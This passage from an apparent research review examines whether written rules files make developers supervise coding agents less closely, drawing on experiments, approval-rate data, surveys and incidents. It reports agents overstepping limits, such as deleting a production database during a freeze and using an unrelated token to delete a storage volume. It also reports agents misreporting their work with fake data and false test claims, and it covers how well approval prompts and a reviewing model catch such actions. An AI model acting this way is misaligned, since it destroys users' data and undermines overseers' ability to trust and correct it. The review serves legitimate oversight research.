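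But that smaller sample is split unevenly, with 16 rule-writers and 34 and 44 people in the other two groups. Such a split would be very unlikely if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group. More people may have quit the rule-writing version because it had an extra step. Yan reports only completed sessions, and the people who finished could differ from any who quit.

The three groups differed in more than who wrote the rules. Rule-writers saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve every action, and other actions ran automatically between prompts. Having fewer prompts probably isn't the main cause, because the model-reviewed group saw even fewer and approved only 46% of the overreach. But participants in that group knew that the assistant asked when it was unsure, which gave them a reason to be suspicious, whereas a prompt told rule-writers only that the action fell under one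 of their own "ask" rules.

Choosing "ask" may also have changed how people judged the action. Someone who has just declined to forbid all spending has, in a sense, accepted that some spending is fine, so approving the lounge pass may feel consistent with that choice. This would be an effect of writing rules, but a different one from paying less attention, and telling people to concentrate wouldn't fix it.

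Judging by their time per prompt, rule-writers did not appear to rush. Yan's totals work out to roughly 9 seconds per prompt for them and 8 seconds for the people who approved every action. The comparison is crude because only the second group received prompts for the five routine actions, which may have lowered its average. Time is also a poor measure of attention, but rule-writers who clicked through without reading would probably have spent less time on each prompt.

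It is unclear how many of the approvals were mistakes, because an action counted as overreach if the day's tasks did not require it, whether or not the participant minded. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have welcomed the call.

Some approvals did conflict with what participants had said earlier. Before the session, Yan asked them how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" later saw a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have stopped caring, or the actual details may have changed their minds. Saying yes was also easy because no real money or messages were involved.

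The biggest obstacle to applying the study to rules files is that software enforced the study's rules. When participants chose "never" for a category, the software blocked every action in it, stopping 31 cases of overreach in total, so a participant who chose "never" for deletions was right to stop worrying about them. The weakness was in the "ask" rules, which left the decision to the supervisor, as a harness does when it pauses before every `psql` command.

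Yan's experiment shows that a system with rules can block less than one without them, while people feel just as much in control. It doesn't show that the rules made people less vigilant, and it provides little evidence about an unenforced line in CLAUDE.md.

### The missing comparison

Among papers posted online in 2025 and 2026, no experiment seems to have isolated the effect of a written safeguard, or of supervisors knowing that nothing enforces it. So the claim that people check less when they believe in a rule still lacks a direct test.

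Two recent studies tested a related measure by giving people warnings about AI. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 303 people to one of three kinds of warning about an AI agent. People noticed trouble more often with the more intrusive warnings, but those who missed it often trusted the agent more afterwards. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged questionable replies. After two weeks, nearly all of them reported greater awareness of the possible harms, but their behaviour did not necessarily change noticeably. Telling supervisors that a rule is unenforced could also raise awareness without changing behaviour, so an experiment should measure both.

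In a direct test, researchers could show every participant the same recorded agent session, with approval prompts at the same points, so that the rule couldn't change the agent's behaviour. One group would see no rules file, a second would see a file containing "never touch the production database", and a third would see the same file with a notice that nothing enforces it. The recording would include one command that breaks the rule and another that does harm the file doesn't mention, such as deleting a customer's documents. Researchers would count how many people inspected each command and how many refused it.

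The results would help distinguish between the explanations. If people with the plain file checked less than those without one, and the notice restored their checking, the likely cause would be a mistaken belief about enforcement. If they checked less even with the notice, the file might be reassuring them despite their having accurate information about enforcement. If all the groups checked about equally, any effect would have to be small or slow to develop. If people checked less for the harm the file doesn't mention, that would suggest the reassurance spreads beyond the rule's subject, as the bicycle-helmet experiment hinted.

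Such a test would have to be larger than the experiments so far. Yan's largest group had 44 people. Suppose 60% of supervisors catch the forbidden command without a rules file and 45% catch it with one. If each person sees one such command, researchers would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

A single session might still miss the effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners say they monitor an agent more or less closely depending on the perceived risk, their trust in the agent, the time available and how tired they are. Most of these stay steady during a short laboratory session but can change over an afternoon at work.

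## Records of how developers use coding agents

Usage logs and code repositories record what people clicked, typed and accepted over months of ordinary work on real projects. They rarely show which of the agent's actions the supervisor should have refused, so the same figures can come from a careful supervisor or a careless one.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and argues for letting a second model review actions instead. The article gives no sample size, period or breakdown by type of action. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

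A 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose 70 of 1,000 prompts propose something harmful. A supervisor who reads them all and refuses only those 70 approves 93% and makes every decision correctly. A supervisor who ignores the content and refuses a random 7% of prompts also approves 93%, but lets through about 65 of the 70 harmful actions and refuses about 65 harmless ones.

The rate reveals even less when harmful actions are rare. It equals

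(1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*

where *p* is the share of harmful actions, *a* the approval rate for harmless actions and *b* the approval rate for harmful ones. Only *b* shows whether the supervisor catches harm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a supervisor who catches every harmful action and one who catches none will differ in their overall approval rates by a tenth of a percentage point.

Anthropic finds it telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The plan rejections show that users do object to some things, but a plan contains many choices a developer might reasonably want to change, and a request to run the tests contains almost none.

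These figures also cover only a selected set of prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without one. The figures can therefore miss people who approve everything, because they can turn prompts off, and routine commands that the rules already allow. Both omissions should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts, so 97% is somewhat more worrying than it first looks.

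Users can read an approval prompt carefully and still lack the information they need to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found 31 in which the prompt gave too little information, such as only the name of a script.

### One dangerous prompt

Researchers can't measure how often people approve harmful actions without knowing which actions are harmful, so Anthropic showed a known harmful one to 1,053 paid testers working with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

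Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped just six commands that the model would have allowed, so using both checks would have been barely better than using the model alone.

Anthropic also reports that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with attention drifting during uneventful work. However, Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If it wasn't, the late group might contain more people who were rushing from the start.

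The testers had no production database at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Developers at work may do better. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of the overreach, but they saw only a few prompts, all plainly worded. Still, 13.6% is so low that it is hard to attribute entirely to low stakes.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions may differ in other ways.

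The reviewing model makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using the records of people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

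One reading is that people become complacent and stop checking individual actions after hundreds of sessions without a disaster. The extra interruptions need not mean that they are watching for danger. In Anthropic's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user had received enough help. Once a user has turned off approval prompts, stopping the agent midway is also the main way left to refuse an action, so interruptions would rise even if the user objected no more often than before. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* likewise stresses that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

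Anthropic favors another interpretation, that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. These users interrupt nearly twice as often, which they would have little reason to do if they had stopped paying attention. With practice, they may have learned when an agent is likely to go wrong.

Both can be true of the same person, because watching works for only some problems. A developer can stop an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but can't stop a command that empties the orders table in a second. A supervisor who plans to step in later has in effect chosen not to check such commands. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

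The data don't show how much of the change comes from experience. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time started everyone on manual approval. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

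Other records show that people who delegate more to agents don't necessarily object less often to what the agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Between February and September 2026, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Yet in Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, whether the agent had written all of the code or none of it.

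Security flaws still entered the code despite these objections. In sessions where agents wrote virtually everything, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together. Developers also kept more of the agent's lines in those agent-written sessions (65.0%, compared with 55.9%), which Baumann and colleagues say could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

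### When developers object

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers object to in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They used a language model to search the logs for "misalignment", meaning breakdowns that were visible because the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

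The agent violated an explicit constraint from the developer in 38.3% of the episodes. It misreported its own work in 22.6%, for instance by saying that a test had passed when it hadn't, and overreached in 10.2%. An episode could count in more than one category. More than a quarter of the misreporting episodes also involved a constraint violation, typically because the agent said it had met a condition that it hadn't.

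Tang and colleagues classed 90.5% of episodes as causing only extra effort or lost trust, and 8.4% as causing damage that was easy to reverse. They classed 11 episodes as causing damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. However, the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample.

Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and 91.5% of those needed the developer to push back. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on continuous oversight, but much of the result follows from how the study counted mistakes. A mistake counted only if a developer objected to it, so errors that an agent quietly fixed itself would usually be left out.

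The same definition excludes the cases that matter most for complacency, those in which an agent broke a rule and the supervisor never noticed, because an episode requires an objection. Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have improved, or developers may have noticed less. Constraint violations made up a growing share of the episodes, which could mean that agents improved faster at writing code than at following instructions, or that developers gave them more constraints.

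### Pull requests with few comments

Many projects check the work again after the session. A developer submits the finished work as a pull request, a proposed code change that others can discuss before someone merges it into the project. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an agent to pull requests that people wrote alone, from the same projects and period. The table covers merged requests. "Established" contributors were in the top half by how much of the project's existing code they had written, and "newcomers" had written none of it.

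| Who submitted the change | Average comments | Average time to merge | No feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established contributor with an agent | 0.68 | 1.0 days | 61% |
| Newcomer with an agent | 0.18 | 0.2 days | 87% |
| Established contributor alone | 2.58 | 2.3 days | 15% |
| Newcomer alone | 2.99 | 3.7 days | 23% |
| Agent under its own account | 3.25 | 2.4 days | 2% |

The percentages are calculated from the study's counts. Gao and colleagues themselves give about 80% for newcomers with an agent. Projects normally check newcomers' work more carefully, but here they seem to have checked the work of newcomers who used an agent the least. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used agents mainly for easy tasks, but didn't test this.

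The last row of the table is a reason for caution about concluding that reviewers simply trust AI-written code. Nearly all the changes that agents submitted under their own accounts received human feedback, which simple trust would not predict. This is probably because of how the study counts reviewers. When an agent submits under its own account, the developer who started it counts as another person, and any instructions to the agent count as feedback. When the change comes from the developer's account, the developer counts as the author, and any checking they did before submitting isn't recorded. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that this counting method alone determines whether agents' pull requests appear to get more or less independent review than people's.

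The rows also mix different products. Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit changes through the developer's account, while Copilot and Devin have their own accounts. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects typically decided on Codex's pull requests in under an hour, but took 13 hours for Copilot's and 9 for Devin's. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests took six minutes or less to merge. That is too short for much discussion, but the developer may have read the code before opening the request.

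In newer records, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. They note that Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if individual reviewers became less careful while more projects began to require a review.

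Human review at one company also held up better than the 2025 data would suggest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that had told its developers to double their output. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review replaced part of the human review. But AI-written pull requests were still as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments than other requests by the same author in the same month.

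### Rules files and the amount of review

No published record seems to show whether supervisors check less in projects that have a rules file. Russo asked a similar question, whether a project's stated policy on agents helps explain how it handles pull requests from agents, but too few projects had such a policy to test this. Gao and colleagues looked for guidance on AI in documents for human contributors but did not cover AGENTS.md.

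Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, analysed 2,870 pull requests that changed agents' instruction files and found that over 70% received no substantive review. A supervisor who assumes that colleagues have vetted the rules in the team's instruction files will therefore often be wrong.

A vendor could study the main question with data it already has, by comparing how often the same people refuse prompts before and after a project gains a rules file. It would still have to separate complacency from the effect of the rules themselves, because a good rule also leaves fewer proposals worth refusing.

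### What the logs leave out

A log can't show whether the supervisor read the server address in a prompt. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) notes that maintainers may inspect a change without writing anything, so missing comments don't show that nobody reviewed it. Recorded reviews don't always involve a person either. Among agent-written pull requests with at least one review, 57.6% had reviews only from other AI agents.

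Logs also don't record why a developer approved an action. One developer may approve a database command because they think the harness enforces the line in CLAUDE.md, another because they know the password only gives access to the test copy of the database, and a third because they are tired. All three approvals produce the same log entry, which is why *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

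A log also cannot show whether a supervisor would have caught a harmful command. If an agent proposes nothing harmful for six months, a supervisor who reads every command and one who reads none can leave identical records.

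## What developers say in surveys and interviews

In surveys and interviews, researchers can ask developers what they believed when they approved a command, which usage logs don't record. Asking is also the most direct way to find out whether developers think an unenforced rule protects them.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Most lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code. The sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because the person had finished suspiciously fast.

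Respondents rated how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading secrets, changing production settings and connecting to the internet. Of the 105 people who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the other 97 people, 65 (67%) did.

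So people who read code carefully were not clearly more careful about actions, but the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful code reviewers' odds of approving actions this way could be less than half those of other reviewers, or somewhat higher.

The 61% also sounds worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was connecting to the internet, external services or other tools, at 36% of all respondents, compared with 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files. Quickly approving a familiar, low-risk request can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat such approvals as a habit, not a mistake. They didn't ask about allowlists, which let chosen commands run without a prompt and so change which prompts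 a developer sees.

Some habits of reviewing code carried over to reviewing actions. Respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

The most common safeguard, used by 63% of respondents, was requiring an approval or a warning before risky actions. Since 64% of all respondents often approved something without close review, at least a quarter must have done both, though not necessarily for the same actions. These developers rely on a safeguard that works only if they read what it shows them. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most of the others would have had trouble finding a bad approval afterwards.

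Wu and colleagues found that greater agent autonomy was associated with more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, but was not significantly related to the use of safeguards in any of 110. This doesn't support the idea that developers relaxed because enforced controls protected them. If they had, those who gave their agents the most freedom should also have had the most safeguards. Wu and colleagues don't report whether people who had a particular safeguard reviewed actions less closely than people who didn't, which would be the most direct evidence on complacency.

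### Incidents and unread approvals

Most respondents, 73%, knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Knowing of one was associated with less careful self-reported review. Of the 147 who knew of one, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds of often approving actions this way were still 2.76 times as high among those who knew of one (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

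Cause and effect may be reversed. The question covered practices that developers can encounter at work, such as an agent writing a password into code. Developers who give an agent a lot of freedom will probably see more of these practices. The analysis adjusted for the amount of use, but not for how much freedom people gave the agent or how many prompts they had to answer.

Another possibility, which Wu and colleagues raise, is that informed developers have moved their attention from approving actions to watching the agent work. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. But they stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a poor approach. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

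The way people answer surveys could also produce the pattern. Some respondents tick many boxes whatever the question, and some are more candid, so a person who admits to knowing about bad practices may also admit to careless approvals. Leaving out the 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven types of action didn't change the result, but less obvious differences in how people answer could still explain it.

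The survey offers little support for a more flattering explanation, that people who know about incidents set up stronger controls and so need to read less. Respondents who were more worried about the risks were no more likely to use safeguards. This is only an indirect test, because worrying about risks is different from knowing about incidents.

The reverse explanation seems at least as likely as the idea that hearing about accidents makes people careless. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven types of action. These developers probably differ from the rest in how they use agents or fill in questionnaires, since it seems unlikely that working on dangerous systems makes people reckless.

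### Relaxing inside a sandbox

*Let the Agent Do It?* asked more directly how protections affect people's decisions. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, 13 of them at companies with more than 500 employees. They then surveyed 115 others, mostly to see whether the same patterns appeared in a larger group. They recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents. The 107 respondents who answered the questions about permission requests could choose several of these statements:

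| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check the file they name | 31.8% |
| I look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

(This wording is paraphrased.) Fewer than half of the developers say they read requests carefully, and a third say they have become less careful. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". This account fits the theory that attention drifts during long uneventful stretches, which can happen without the developer believing anything about a rule.

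Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment because they relied on the sandbox. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, 81.3% when the agent's access had clear bounds, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions.

People therefore say they grant permission more readily when protections are in place, but this doesn't necessarily mean they check less. A developer can read a command carefully and approve it because they see that the sandbox makes it harmless.

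A sandbox can also justify reading less, but only for the harms it prevents. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. A sandbox covering that workspace would have allowed all of those edits.

A line in CLAUDE.md doesn't justify the same relaxation, and the survey can't show whether developers treat it differently, because "safeguards" that constrain risky actions could mean a deny rule, a hook or a written prohibition. The gap between 82% and 55% might mean that developers trust isolated environments more than rules. It might also mean only that "safeguards" was a vaguer term than "isolated environment", so fewer people recognised their own setup in it.

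The same problem affects a later item, in which 50.5% said they established guardrails in advance through configuration or skills. Configuration can include deny rules, while a skill is mostly text. An interviewee who set limits in advance said "there are directories you can't touch, or commands you can't play with", which could describe either kind of limit. The researchers don't specify which the interviewee meant, and they don't report asking anyone to tell the two apart.

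### Passing tests and agreed plans

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they put very uneven effort into four forms of oversight: configuring the agent, planning with it, monitoring it and reviewing the result. Reviewing came up most and monitoring was rare. Most developers never set out to follow the agent's reasoning as it worked. The researchers suspect this was because developers gave their agents small tasks, which often finished within a minute. Agents now work for much longer, so it may no longer be reasonable to leave them unmonitored.

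One shortcut developers used to get through reviewing was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A developer argued that if the tests captured everything the designers wanted, the team would never need to look at the code. Several developers recognised that this depends on how good the tests are.

Even excellent tests of the code may reveal nothing about what the agent did. The order test in the earlier example would pass even if the agent had fixed it by emptying the production table. Tests resemble an enforced control because software runs them and the model can't simply ignore the result, but they check only what somebody thought to test.

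Developers also often assumed that the agent had followed the plan they agreed with it. One read the plan and the result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between". This shortcut comes closer to trusting a written rule, because a plan, like a rules file, is text that the agent may not follow.

Plans also seem to make some developers watch their agents less. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers at work and then analysed 102 Reddit threads from the summer of 2026, with almost 13,000 comments. Developers in these threads said a well-structured plan let them stop monitoring and wait. One reported that agents could run for days without interruption and produce clean code.

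This is the closest that developers in these studies come to saying that written instructions reduce their checking, but it doesn't establish that rules files make them complacent. A good plan can improve the agent's work, so less watching may be the right response, and many of the developers had tests or a second agent checking the result. Reddit posts about a successful method are also a poor guide to how often it fails. Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most material on supervision, so the developers in them probably think about the subject more than most.

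### Do developers know which rules are enforced?

Some developers recognize that agents don't reliably follow written instructions. One quoted by Park and colleagues said that an agent can read written guidance and then stop following it as the session fills up, whereas a hook "fires every time whether the model thinks it's relevant or not". Another said that having to repeat an instruction to the agent was a sign of a missing hook. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that the agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent.

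Others were in a poor position to know. One of the 17 worked with an agent that another team had set up, and another had hardly explored the configuration and used the default mode. A third called the project's instruction file "the most important asset", which someone could say whether or not they understood what the file can do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, which suggests that the harness didn't make them easy to see.

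In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched 14 of them work on a short task with Google's Gemini CLI. Before starting, one engineer wrote a configuration file for the agent, specifying code style and error handling. He said the file gave him more confidence in reviewing the agent's output.

Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned, and he was not one of them. That doesn't show that the file made him careless, since eleven others missed such problems too and his file covered style and error handling, not security. His added confidence may have been well founded on those subjects. The case shows only that at least one developer held this belief, and that a developer can be confident in a file and still miss a problem on a subject it never addressed.

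Researchers have made the question harder to answer by grouping written limits with enforced ones. Bappy and colleagues discuss this configuration file under the heading of restricting an agent's permissions, alongside an engineer who had removed his agent's ability to write files. Dhanorkar and colleagues count deny lists and custom instructions as the same form of oversight. The grouping is sensible for a study of how developers organise their work, since both kinds of limit are set before the task and are meant to restrict the agent. However, it means these studies record that developers set limits without recording whether anything would enforce them.

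Voria and colleagues write that governing agents through rules files rests on an "untested assumption" that agents follow the instructions. This assumption may well be common, but their study examined agents' behavior rather than developers' expectations. None of these surveys or interviews reports asking developers which of their own rules the harness would enforce and checking their answers against the actual settings. It is therefore plausible, but almost undocumented, that developers believe written rules protect people.

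### Why people may report too few lapses

Developers are expected to read every request carefully, so they have a reason to say they do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written pull requests, warns that faulty memory and the wish to look good can both make answers differ from practice. Anonymity helps with the wish to look good, and Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce memory errors by asking about the past month or a recent typical month.

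Developers can appear more careful when a survey asks a general question than when it asks about a specific habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. At least a fifth of respondents therefore made the first claim but not the second. They may have meant that they look closely at the risky requests.

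Specific questions about code have a similar effect. About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. The two figures don't conflict, because the samples differ and the second standard is stricter, but neither can be used as the overall share of careful reviewers.

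What people say they care about also doesn't reliably predict what they do minutes later. Bappy and colleagues interviewed the 14 engineers about security immediately before the coding task, and several named specific weaknesses to look out for. None of them mentioned security in their first request to the agent. This may be partly because the task didn't matter. One engineer was satisfied with the result but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his actual job.

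People can misjudge their own attention even when they have nothing to hide. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 20 of the 32 reviewers said a label marking code as AI-written made no difference to how they reviewed it, yet reviewers spent longer looking at code with the label. Their answers made them seem less attentive than they were, so self-reports don't always overstate attention.

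Surveys and interviews almost have to undercount missed dangers. A developer who reads a `psql` command, overlooks the production address and approves it can truthfully tick "I read them carefully". In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 99.1% of participants had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and they could count only the bugs that had come to light. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that a third of participants admitted to becoming less careful, and describes that figure as probably an underestimate.

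## Incidents in which a written rule was the main protection

People can't report dangers they never noticed in a survey, but they are likely to notice damage such as a deleted database. In three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent did damage that its written instructions should have prevented. These cases show that a written rule can fail, but a case shows that the rule also made someone less careful only if there is some sign that the supervisor trusted it and left something unchecked as a result.

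### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, whose agent writes and deploys apps. He declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

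No software enforced the freeze. SaaStr wrote afterwards that a true code freeze was impossible on Replit. It also explained that the agent could reach live data while still developing the app because the preview and live versions shared one database, which SaaStr had never suspected. Replit later confirmed, in an announcement quoted by PulseAugur, that its apps had worked this way.

Lemkin doesn't seem to have trusted the freeze much. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters, and someone who trusts a rule has little reason to keep repeating it. Some of the warnings may have concerned another problem, because The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the same number from a video in which Lemkin also complained about invented records. Before he discovered the deletion, he had caught the agent covering up bugs with fake data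 and reports.

Lemkin's assumption that the preview version had its own database probably mattered more. With separate databases, an agent that broke the freeze could have destroyed only test data, so the assumption gave him some reason to keep working with an agent he knew to be unreliable. But the protection he wrongly believed he had was a technical separation, not the written freeze.

Lemkin also came close to losing the data for good. The agent told him Replit couldn't restore the database, and he found out only later that it could. He told Fortune that even with what he now knows, "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged the agent's claims about the damage. Accepting such a claim is automation bias, but it happened after the deletion, so it can't have caused it.

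NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit then gave each app separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode was a real freeze.

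On 20 July, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit. He reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later, when he already knew the rule was unreliable.

### An instruction to wait

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands on its user's computer. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk.

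Screenshots show that Yue asked what the agent was doing at 6:00 pm, then told it to stop in messages sent at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent carried on, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The agent reported that it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long for the model. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction got lost. If so, the model acted without the rule in its context rather than disregarding it.

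The agent's own account is weak evidence against the compaction explanation. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" (Landymore, *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*). But her question had just reminded it of the instruction, and a model can produce a fluent apology without any record of why it acted. According to CoClaw, a website about the agent, nobody has independently confirmed the compaction explanation.

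Yue may have had enforced controls available. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message, according to Tom's Hardware. Her messages in the screenshots all contained other words, such as "STOP OPENCLAW". If the readers were right, a message containing only "stop" might have halted the agent, while her longer messages went to the model as ordinary text. OpenClaw's documentation also described action plans that wait for the user's approval, but CoClaw points out that this doesn't show what Yue had set up.

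Of the three supervisors, Yue comes closest to admitting complacency. She called the accident a "rookie mistake" and wrote that she "got overconfident" because the same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks and the agent had gained her trust.

This fits the theory that people relax after a long run without trouble. It is less clear that the rule itself made her relax. For weeks she had presumably seen the agent make suggestions and wait, so she had evidence both that the agent behaved well and that the instruction worked. She doesn't separate the two in her account, and perhaps she couldn't. Her test inbox was also too small to fill the model's context, so the test couldn't reveal the weakness she later blamed.

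She noticed the deletions while they were still happening and reacted within minutes, so the case doesn't show that she watched less closely either. Her overconfidence showed earlier, when she gave the agent access to an important inbox. An experiment that measured only how carefully people read approval prompts would miss a decision like that.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent responded by writing a new "hard rule" into its own memory. This is still only a written rule, though storing it in memory might help the instruction persist through the next long session.

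### The token at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage their bookings. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI coding tool. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

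In its later explanation, the agent quoted one written rule never to guess and another never to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked. Crane says these match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The Git rule didn't literally cover the deletion, because the agent sent a request to a hosting company and ran no Git command. A human colleague would probably have seen that the point of the rule applied, but a deny rule based on its exact words wouldn't have stopped the deletion.

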